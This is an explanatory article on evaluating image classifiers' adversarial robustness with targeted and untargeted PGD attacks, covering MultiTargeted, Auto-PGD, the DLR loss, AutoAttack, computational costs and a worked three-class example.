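# Targeted PGD attacks over all wrong classes, compared with untargeted PGD, for measuring robustness

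## Adversarial examples, PGD and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The effect is best known from image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note that this early work also found that the same altered image often fools several classifiers, even when their architectures or training data differ.

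To measure how well a classifier withstands such changes, researchers attack it and count the images it still classifies correctly. They most often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the classifier's gradients towards an error. They can run it as a single search for any wrong answer or as a separate search for each wrong answer. The two procedures can produce different figures for the same model, although both are meant to determine whether an error exists.

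For an image $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes $C$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing their order. If $y$ is the true class, the prediction is correct as long as $z_y$ exceeds every other logit, so one wrong class with a logit above $z_y$ is enough to cause an error.

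### The threat model

An attacker with no restrictions could replace the image with a picture of something else, so measuring robustness requires limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They require evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting), because nobody should count on a defence staying secret. Here, "threat model" mostly refers to the attacker's capabilities, meaning the set $S(x)$ of altered images that the attacker may submit in place of $x$.

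That set is usually a ball around the original image, $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$, cut off where pixel values would leave their valid range. Two versions are common:

- The $\ell_\infty$ ball limits the largest change to any single value. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 levels, and all of them may move at once.
- The $\ell_2$ ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A typical budget is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 such values, so an even spread allows each about 2.3 levels out of 255, but the attacker may also spend the budget on a few pixels.

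Evaluators keep $\epsilon$ small so that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow idea of an attack, since real attackers may rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. They defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too, though passing the test does not imply that it will withstand those conditions.

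Four datasets recur in this literature. The number of classes in each determines how many separate searches a class-by-class attack must run for each image.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Wrong classes per image | Common $\ell_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour images of animals and vehicles | 10 | 9 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small colour images, finer categories | 100 | 99 | 8/255 |
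| ImageNet | Larger photographs | 1,000 | 999 | 4/255 |

### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right for *every* change in the permitted set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, use this definition, which for $n$ test images amounts to

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_c z_c(x') = y_i \ \text{ for all } x' \in S(x_i)\right].$$

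The difficulty lies in the words "for all". The ball contains far too many images to try, and computing the exact value is NP-hard for these balls even when the network has a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack. If it finds an altered image that the classifier gets wrong, the matter is settled and the original image counts as a failure. If it finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the evaluator cannot tell which. It follows that

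$$\text{measured value} = \text{true value} + \text{share of images with an error that the attack missed}.$$

The last term is never negative, so any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose 550 of 1,000 images survive the attack, but 60 of those have an adversarial example somewhere in their balls that it missed. The evaluator reports 55%, while the true figure is 49%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called this kind of gap the model's "obscurity" to the attack. Mathematical certificates prove a lower bound, although Croce and colleagues caution that it is often well below the true value.

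Weak attacks thus make models look safer than they are. A CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under attack at $\epsilon = 8/255$, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% when the attacker took a single gradient step, 50.0% with 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% with 20. The drop can be far larger. Uesato and colleagues used a stronger search at the same budget to reduce the accuracy of a defence named PixelDefend to below 10%, from 75% under its original style of evaluation.

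Among attacks that respect the same threat model, the lowest measured robust accuracy is always the closest to the true value. Carlini and colleagues also recommend pooling attacks image by image, so that an image counts as a failure if any of the attacks breaks it. A class-by-class attack pools its searches, one for each wrong class, in the same way.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

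PGD increases a smooth surrogate loss $L$ rather than the 0–1 classification error, because that error stays constant under almost every tiny change to the image and so has no useful gradient. A run under an $\ell_\infty$ threat model proceeds as follows.

1. **Random start.** Pick a random point $x^{(0)}$ inside the permitted set.
2. **Gradient step.** Compute how $L$ changes with each pixel value, and move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $L$. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
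3. **Projection.** Bring the result back into the permitted set by clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the valid pixel range.
4. **Repetition.** Go back to step 2 for a set number of steps, checking along the way whether the classifier has made an error. One error is enough to stop.
5. **Restart.** If no error has turned up, begin again from a new random point.

Steps 2 and 3 together are the formula

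$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{Proj}_{S(x)}\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right).$$

Take a pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 and steps of 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The value may range from 92 to 108. If the run starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it stays until the gradient changes sign. Under an $\ell_2$ threat model the step usually follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length $\epsilon$ if it has become too long. (The search climbs, so "ascent" would be the more accurate name, but "descent" has stuck.)

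PGD is run from several random starting points because the loss has many local maxima, and the starting point affects which one a run reaches. It is not obvious how much these restarts help. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were very close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. Yet in their MNIST results, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20, and to 89.3% with 20 starts and 100 steps. Runs with similar losses can evidently have different outcomes, since a small difference in loss can decide whether an image is misclassified. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which at least 10 random starts proved effective, and they suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack still improves.

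### The cross-entropy loss and the margin loss

Two surrogate losses dominate. In the notation of Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, they are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i} \qquad \text{(cross-entropy loss)}$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i \qquad \text{(margin loss)}$$

The cross-entropy loss equals $-\log p_y$, so raising it lowers the probability of the true class. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, and it is positive exactly when the classifier makes an error. Some papers write it with the opposite sign and minimise it.

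Lowering the probability of the true class does not always cause an error. Suppose a model gives the true class 40% and each of nine other classes less than 7%. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. If the model instead gives the true class 45% and a single rival 55%, the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore select the first point over the second, even though only the second is adversarial.

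The losses also weight wrong classes differently. Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck. The margin loss is −1, and its gradient involves only cat and dog. The cross-entropy gradient includes every class but weights each wrong class by its probability, here about 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck, so truck has almost no influence on the direction of the step.

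The choice of loss matters more for some models than for others. Gowal and colleagues report that cross-entropy and the margin loss do about equally well for most models, with the margin loss sometimes slightly ahead. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a clearer difference across 43 models. Under a well-tuned PGD attack, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Their collection included defences that interfere with gradients, which may explain part of the disagreement.

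### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Both losses above belong to untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. A targeted attack fixes one wrong class $t$ in advance and pushes the image towards it. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, describes the untargeted attack as maximising the loss on the true label and the targeted attack as minimising the loss on the target label. A targeted attack can also maximise the logit difference $z_t - z_y$. If this difference becomes positive, the classifier has made an error, even if a third class has the highest logit.

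Carlini and colleagues warn that trying a targeted attack on each wrong class can work better than one untargeted attack. The untargeted attack has the easier task in principle, since every successful targeted attack also produces an untargeted error. But many untargeted attacks reduce confidence in the correct answer, while targeted ones increase confidence in another, and the two directions are not exact opposites. Carlini and Wagner had earlier described the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the closest result. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack uses this idea of targeting different classes, as do two of the four components of AutoAttack, the standard test by Croce and Hein.

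The terms for choosing targets cause confusion. Carlini and Wagner measured how large a change each target required and reported three figures: the "average case" is a target drawn at random, the "best case" is the wrong class that is easiest to reach, and the "worst case" is the hardest. "Best" and "worst" here mean best and worst for the attacker. In robustness measurement, "worst case" usually means worst for the model, which is the easiest target.

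Suppose a change of 3/255 is enough to make the model classify the cat image from the earlier example as a dog, but making it classify the image as a truck takes 14/255. With a budget of 8/255, the search for dog succeeds and the search for truck fails. The image counts as a failure in robust accuracy because one error inside the ball is enough. An evaluator who tested only the hardest target would record the image as robust. One who picked a single target at random, as some evaluations of ImageNet defences did, would get a result that depends on which target they picked. From here on, "worst case" means worst for the model, and "easiest target" and "hardest target" replace Carlini and Wagner's labels.

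### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Most models that hold up under strong attacks owe it to adversarial training. At each training step the developer runs an attack on the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right],$$

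where $\theta$ stands for the weights. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. The method costs accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for $\epsilon = 8/255$ and found an average of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust of them reached 93.6% and 75.28%, against 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary classifier.

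A model can also resist PGD through gradient masking, even though adversarial examples still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes gradient masking as a local gradient direction that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Croce and Hein demonstrate this with a CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that the softmax put nearly all probability on one class. The cross-entropy gradient then rounded to zero in almost every coordinate, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing all logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predictions, which made the robustness measurement much more accurate.

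In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an evaluator can check, such as a one-step attack that beats PGD, random sampling that finds errors where PGD found none, or a larger budget that fails to raise the attack's success rate.

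## How an attack runs through the wrong classes one by one

A class-by-class attack needs very little that PGD does not already have. PGD restarts from several random points anyway, and it can use a different surrogate loss each time. In MultiTargeted, Gowal and colleagues give every restart its own target class $t$ and replace the cross-entropy or margin loss with the logit difference

$$L_t = z_t - z_y.$$

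The random starts, gradient steps and projections stay the same.

### The MultiTargeted algorithm

For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the attack runs as follows.

1. **List the targets.** Put all $C - 1$ wrong classes on a list.
2. **Take the next target.** Call it $t$.
3. **Start at random.** Pick a point inside the permitted set $S(x)$.
4. **Search.** Take $K$ gradient steps that raise $z_t - z_y$, with a projection after each.
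5. **Check.** If the classifier predicts anything other than $y$ at any step, record the image as a failure and stop.
6. **Move on.** If no error has turned up, return to step 2. At the end of the list, begin again with new random starts if the budget allows.

The check in step 5 counts any misclassification, whether or not the predicted class is $t$. Suppose a search on the cat image from earlier targets truck, and the logits start at 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck. The search can raise the difference between truck and cat by lowering the logit for cat, which also narrows the gap between dog and cat. After some steps the logits might be 3.8 for cat, 3.9 for dog and 2.5 for truck. The logit difference for truck is still −1.3, so the search has not reached its target, but the classifier now predicts dog. That is an error inside the permitted set, so the image fails. An evaluator who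 counted only the images that reached their target class would discard such errors and overstate robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues accordingly describe MultiTargeted as an untargeted attack, even though each of its runs has a target.

With the margin loss, the target is whichever wrong class has the highest logit at the current point. A search that starts where dog is ahead of truck tends to keep pushing towards dog, even if truck is the only class it could reach within the budget. MultiTargeted keeps the target fixed for the whole run, so which classes get searched no longer depends on the random start. Gowal and colleagues prove that when the logits change linearly with the input within the permitted set, one search per wrong class is certain to find an error if one exists.

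When there are many classes, the attack can run faster by targeting only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits. Setting $T = 1$ targets only the runner-up class, and $T = C - 1$ targets every wrong class. With a smaller $T$, the attack no longer searches for every wrong class, so it relies on the logits to identify the classes that a perturbation can reach.

### Step sizes and optimizer

Gowal and colleagues replace the sign step of standard PGD with Adam, an optimizer that sets the step for each pixel value using running averages of the gradient and its square. They found that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to step size, although the sign step worked better on some models, such as those with saturating activation functions.

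The step size starts at 0.1, drops to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters of it. A run of 200 steps therefore has 100 steps of 0.1, 50 of 0.01 and 50 of 0.001. Pixel values here lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. A step of 0.1 is more than three times the budget, so the projection will often cut it off at the edge of the permitted range. The final steps are about a thirtieth of the budget and can only refine a point the search has already found.

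### Sharing out the restarts

Nine searches have a better chance than one, whatever loss they use, simply because they start from nine random points. A comparison between MultiTargeted and a single untargeted run would therefore mix up the effect of the targets with the effect of the extra starts. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by giving both attacks the same total number of gradient steps:

$$K_1 \times N_r = K_2 \times N_i \times T,$$

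where the untargeted attack makes $N_r$ runs of $K_1$ steps, and MultiTargeted makes $N_i$ runs of $K_2$ steps for each of $T$ targets. In their largest CIFAR-10 test, the untargeted attack had 180 restarts of 1,000 steps. MultiTargeted had 20 restarts of 1,000 steps for each of nine classes, which also comes to 180,000 steps per image.

When a fixed number of restarts is split equally among the target classes, adding targets leaves fewer restarts for each. A total of 180 restarts allows 20 per wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only one per wrong class on CIFAR-100, with 81 left over. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so 180 restarts are too few to try each one even once, and the evaluator must target fewer classes or run more restarts.

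Equal step counts do not guarantee equal tuning. Gowal and colleagues tuned the untargeted attack by grid search over optimizers, losses and step sizes, including the schedule described above. They used one fixed set of values for MultiTargeted because they found it less sensitive to these choices. If this difference had any effect, it favoured the untargeted attack. Croce and Hein were less strict about matching step counts when they chose the parts of AutoAttack. They compared untargeted attacks with five restarts against targeted versions with nine target classes, which at 100 steps per run means 500 steps against 900.

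### PGD+MT

Gowal and colleagues also combined the two approaches in an attack called PGD+MT. It makes one run with each logit difference and one with the margin loss, then repeats. With ten classes there are nine logit differences, so each round consists of ten runs and takes about 11% more computation than MultiTargeted. They added the extra run because the margin loss sometimes does better when the logits do not change linearly.

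Adding the margin-loss run made little difference in their 1,000-step tests. Measured robust accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues fell from 44.05% to 44.03%, or about two images in 10,000. On an MNIST model by the same group it fell from 88.43% to 88.36%, about seven images, which Gowal and colleagues attributed mainly to the additional restarts. On a second CIFAR-10 model, trained with a method called TRADES, it stayed at 53.07%. With ten classes, the margin-loss run takes little extra computation and offers some protection against missed attacks, but these results are not a strong reason to require it.

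### Auto-PGD

With MultiTargeted, the evaluator still has to set a step size, and a poor choice can weaken any version of PGD. Croce and Hein found that the best fixed step size varied from model to model, and that with a fixed step size the loss levelled off after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer did not necessarily make it stronger. Their Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the run, leaving only the number of steps to choose.

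Under an $\ell_\infty$ threat model, each iteration has two parts:

$$u^{(k+1)} = \text{Proj}_{S(x)}\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\right)\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{Proj}_{S(x)}\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\left(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\right) + 0.25\left(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\right)\right)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta^{(k)}$. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. This addition, called momentum, keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly while the steps are large.

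The step size starts at $2\epsilon$. With a budget of 8 levels out of 255, that is 16 levels, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

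After each halving, the search resumes from the best point it has found, since smaller steps make sense only around a good candidate. The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, Croce and Hein's formula places them at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores the permitted set with the largest step size for at least the first 22 steps, and can narrow the search more often later. A longer run stretches the whole schedule, including the exploration phase.

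Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three fixed step sizes, on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. All attacks had 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. This is a demanding comparison, because finding the best version for each model requires running all six. Most of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where PGD with a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ did better. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with large steps behaves like an informed random search, which works better when the gradient is misleading.

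### The DLR loss and its targeted form

Automatic step sizes do not help if the loss gives no usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no prediction, so it should not change the measured robustness. But cross-entropy can lose its gradient when a model's logits are very large, as Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment showed. Although the margin loss avoids the softmax, its value still grows in proportion to the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

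Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale by dividing the margin loss by another difference of logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the class with the highest logit at the current point and $\pi_3$ is the class with the third highest. For the cat image, with logits of 5, 4 and 1, the loss is $(4-5)/(5-1) = -0.25$. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.25, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. The margin loss, in contrast, goes from −1 to −1,000. Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect, because the constant cancels in both differences. Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only when the classifier makes an error.

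As long as the prediction is correct, the loss rises when the second-highest logit approaches the true-class logit. Because of the denominator, it also rises when the third-highest logit falls further below the true-class logit. The attack therefore tends to move toward points where only one wrong class is close to overtaking the true class.

For a targeted search, it might seem enough to put $z_t$ in place of the highest wrong-class logit and leave the denominator alone. But if the target is the third-ranked class, the numerator and the denominator are then the same. With truck as the target, the loss would be $-(5-1)/(5-1) = -1$, and it would remain −1 at every point where truck ranked third behind cat. A constant loss has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein therefore use the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits:

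$$L_{\text{DLR}, t} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

Suppose a fourth class, ship, has a logit of 0. The denominator is then 4.5, and the loss for truck is −0.89. If the search raises truck's logit to 2 and the other logits don't change, the loss rises to −0.75, so the gradient again points towards the target. The formula needs at least four classes (the untargeted form needs three), so it can't be used for two-class problems such as spam detection.

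The DLR loss and the margin loss performed almost equally on average across the 43 models with ordinary PGD, but DLR was stronger with Auto-PGD, where it reduced average robust accuracy to 48.53%, compared with 49.46% for the margin loss. Croce and Hein put more weight on the worst cases. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, which matters for an attack that has to work on unfamiliar defences without tuning.

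### The four parts of AutoAttack

The standard version of AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD with two attacks of a different kind.

| Part | Type of search | Target classes | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted | None | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Targeted | 9 | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | Targeted | 9 | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Untargeted | None | 5,000 queries |

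FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the classifier fails on the image if that change is within the budget. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between two classes with a flat surface and moves towards it. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the classifier's scores towards an error, so it can succeed where masked gradients make the other three attacks fail.

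Croce and Hein used targeted versions of FAB and of Auto-PGD with DLR because they gave lower robust accuracy on nearly all the models they tried outside MNIST, and because untargeted FAB is impractical with many classes. Untargeted FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every step to compare all the boundaries around the image, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. Targeted FAB considers only the boundary between the true class and one target, so the time and memory needed per step do not grow with the number of classes.

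They left the cross-entropy part untargeted, partly because it worked best against randomized defences, whose predictions can change from one run to the next. To break such a model, an attack has to make errors likely rather than cause a single one, and raising the cross-entropy loss does this by lowering the model's confidence in the true class.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only nine wrong classes per image, so the two targeted parts each try all of them in turn. With the same settings, they try only 9 of 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999, or less than 1%, on ImageNet.

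Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks for PyTorch, includes a version of targeted Auto-PGD that ranks the classes by their logits on the unaltered image and targets them in order, starting with the runner-up. Any wrong prediction during a run counts as a success, and only the images that the classifier still gets right go on to the next target. By default, each run has 10 steps, a tenth of what AutoAttack uses, and the number of classes is set to 10. With these defaults on CIFAR-100, the attack makes nine short runs per image and targets only nine of the 99 wrong classes.

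### What the searches cost

The cost of a class-by-class attack grows in proportion to the number of targets. At 100 steps per target and one restart, the largest possible number of gradient computations per image is:

| Dataset | Wrong classes | With 9 targets | With all wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 900 | 9,900 |
| ImageNet | 999 | 900 | 99,900 |

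For 1,000 ImageNet images, attacking nine target classes per image takes up to 900,000 gradient computations, and attacking all 999 wrong classes takes up to 99.9 million. Attacks on CIFAR-10 can also take a lot of computation if the evaluator adds steps and restarts. Gowal and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 test used up to 180,000 gradient computations per image, 200 times as many as the targeted Auto-PGD part of AutoAttack.

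Early stopping keeps the actual computation below these limits, because an image needs no further searches once one of them has found an error. Gowal and colleagues note that their procedure can end at the first misclassification, even in the middle of a run, but the Torchattacks code completes all the steps of the current run and then drops the misclassified images before the next target. Trying the most promising class first also helps, since an error on the first of nine targets makes the other eight searches unnecessary.

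Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?* (2025), measured how much computation AutoAttack saves by running its four parts in a fixed order and giving each part only the images that survived the earlier ones. They counted the average number of forward and backward passes per image on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each gradient computation takes one pass of each kind, so nine targets at 100 steps can take up to 1,800 passes. For a large, robust network under the $\ell_\infty$ threat model, the average total was 196 passes after the cross-entropy part and 1,440 after targeted Auto-PGD. The targeted part therefore added 1,244 passes per image, about 30% less than the maximum.

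Nearly all of that computation went to images that targeted Auto-PGD never broke. The cross-entropy part had already eliminated 286 of the 1,000 images, and targeted Auto-PGD broke another 36. The remaining 678 went through all nine targets at 1,800 passes each, which accounts for about 1,220 of the 1,244 passes per image averaged over the whole test set. Early stopping therefore saves the most computation on weak models. On a network that relied on masked gradients, only 244 images were left after the same two parts, and the targeted part added just 487 passes per image.

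The last two parts of AutoAttack raised the total for the robust network from 1,440 to 6,683 passes without breaking any more images. But on the network with masked gradients, Square Attack increased the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator who drops Square Attack to save time needs another way to check whether the gradients are reliable.

Even with early stopping, trying every class on ImageNet takes a lot of computation. If half of 1,000 images survive the attack, those 500 alone require almost 50 million gradient computations across all 999 targets, compared with 450,000 for nine targets.

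## What mathematics shows about searching class by class

A class-by-class attack is worth running only if it finds errors that an untargeted attack with the same number of steps would miss. Both attacks are meant to maximize the same quantity, so it is not obvious why this would happen. If both always found the maximum, they would give the same robust accuracy for every model.

### The exchange of maxima

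Write $L_t(x') = z_t(x') - z_y(x')$ for the logit difference of target class $t$ at an altered image $x'$. The margin loss at $x'$ is the largest of these differences. For every model and every permitted set,

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ \max_{t \neq y} \ L_t(x') \;=\; \max_{t \neq y} \ \max_{x' \in S(x)} \ L_t(x').$$

The left side describes an untargeted attack on the margin loss, which looks for the image where the strongest wrong class does best. The right side describes a class-by-class attack, which finds the best image for each wrong class and then keeps the best of those. The two sides are equal because both give the largest number in a table of margins with one row for each permitted image and one column for each wrong class. The left side takes the maximum of each row first, while the right side starts with the columns.

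Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that the sign of this number determines whether an adversarial example exists. If it is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is zero or negative, the permitted set contains none (a tie between two classes counts as correct here). An attacker can therefore replace the yes-or-no question of whether an error exists with $C - 1$ separate problems that have useful gradients, without changing the answer. Each logit difference is also as smooth as the network itself, whereas the margin loss has a kink wherever one wrong class overtakes another.

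In a footnote, Robey and colleagues compare this result, which holds for any model, with the theorem by Gowal and colleagues, which holds only for linear models. But their result assumes that the attacker has already found the highest point of every $L_t$, while the theorem concerns whether gradient steps will get there. Since the exchange of maxima favours neither attack, any advantage of the class-by-class attack over the margin loss has to come from the search, in particular from how often each search gets stuck.

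### A worked example with three classes

Suppose an input has true class 0 and the attacker can change it in only one way, by an amount $d$ between −1 and 1. The logit differences are

$$z_1 - z_0 = d - 1.2, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -3d - 2.6.$$

At $d = 0$, class 1 is the runner-up, 1.2 below the true class, and class 2 is 2.6 below. Class 1 gains as $d$ increases but is still 0.2 short at $d = 1$. As $d$ decreases, class 2 gains at three times that rate and passes the true class once $d$ falls below about −0.87.

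| $d$ | $z_1 - z_0$ | $z_2 - z_0$ | Margin loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.96 |
| −0.35 | −1.55 | −1.55 | −1.55 | 0.35 |
| 0 | −1.2 | −2.6 | −1.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 | 0.60 |

Both untargeted losses are highest at $d = -1$, where the error is, so a perfect optimizer would find it with either loss, but gradient ascent may miss it. When $d$ is above −0.35, class 1 has the higher wrong-class logit, so the margin loss uses class 1's logit and increases with $d$. A run that starts there moves right and ends at $d = 1$, where the prediction is still correct. Only starts between −1 and −0.35 lead to the error. That range has length 0.65 and the full interval has length 2, so a uniformly random start succeeds with probability 32.5%. The probability that at least one of two independent starts succeeds is $1 - 0.675^2$, or about 54%.

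Cross-entropy does somewhat better. Its value is $\log(1 + e^{d - 1.2} + e^{-3d - 2.6})$, and its slope is zero where

$$e^{d - 1.2} = 3e^{-3d - 2.6}, \qquad \text{that is, at } d = \frac{\ln 3 - 1.4}{4} \approx -0.075.$$

Starts below this point lead to the error and starts above it lead to $d = 1$.

| Loss | Starts that lead to the error | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | Below −0.35 | 32.5% | 54% |
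| Cross-entropy loss | Below about −0.075 | 46% | 71% |
| Logit difference for class 2 | All | 100% | 100% |

A run that targets class 2 has the same slope, −3, at every point, so it reaches $d = -1$ from any start. MultiTargeted makes one run for class 1 and one for class 2, so it always finds the error in two runs. The margin loss needs 12 random starts to reach a 99% chance of success, and cross-entropy needs 8.

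Larger steps would not prevent these failures. Both untargeted losses rise in either direction from a single low point, so an upward step always leads away from that point, and a larger step only reaches the wrong end sooner. Starting at the original input doesn't help either, since $d = 0$ lies on the wrong side of the low point for both losses. An attacker who saves time by targeting only the runner-up would target class 1, the only wrong class that cannot get the highest score.

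Gowal and colleagues introduce their method with two pictures. In the first, half of the starting points lead to the error, so two untargeted runs succeed 75% of the time. In the second, the region where the reachable class scores highest among the wrong classes is much smaller, and two runs succeed only 25% of the time. Each run therefore has about a 13% chance of success, and an attacker would need more than 30 restarts to raise that to 99%.

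### How cross-entropy mixes the classes

Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{t \neq y} p_t \nabla_x z_t.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $1 - p_y$ is the sum of the wrong-class probabilities. Substituting that sum and collecting the terms for each class gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{t \neq y} p_t \, \nabla_x (z_t - z_y).$$

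Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the same form of the cross-entropy gradient while studying rounding errors in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Each term $\nabla_x(z_t - z_y)$ is the gradient that a search targeting class $t$ would follow, so a cross-entropy step combines the gradients of all the targeted searches, weighting each by the model's current probability for its target class.

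In the example, the model at $d = 0$ gives class 1 a probability of 0.219 and class 2 a probability of 0.054, so the cross-entropy slope is $0.219 \times 1 + 0.054 \times (-3) = 0.057$. Class 2's slope is three times as steep, but class 1 has four times the probability, so the step goes right, away from the error. At $d = -0.2$ the probabilities are 0.178 and 0.098, and the cross-entropy slope is −0.115. Class 1 still has the higher logit there, so a step using the margin loss would go right, but an attack using cross-entropy moves left and reaches the error.

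These weights depend on the scale of the logits, even though the predictions don't. Multiplying every logit in the example by 10 would put nearly all of the wrong-class probability on the leading wrong class. Cross-entropy would then behave almost like the margin loss, and its chance of success from one start would fall from 46% to 34%. Dividing every logit by 5 instead would make the weights more even, and cross-entropy would succeed from every start.

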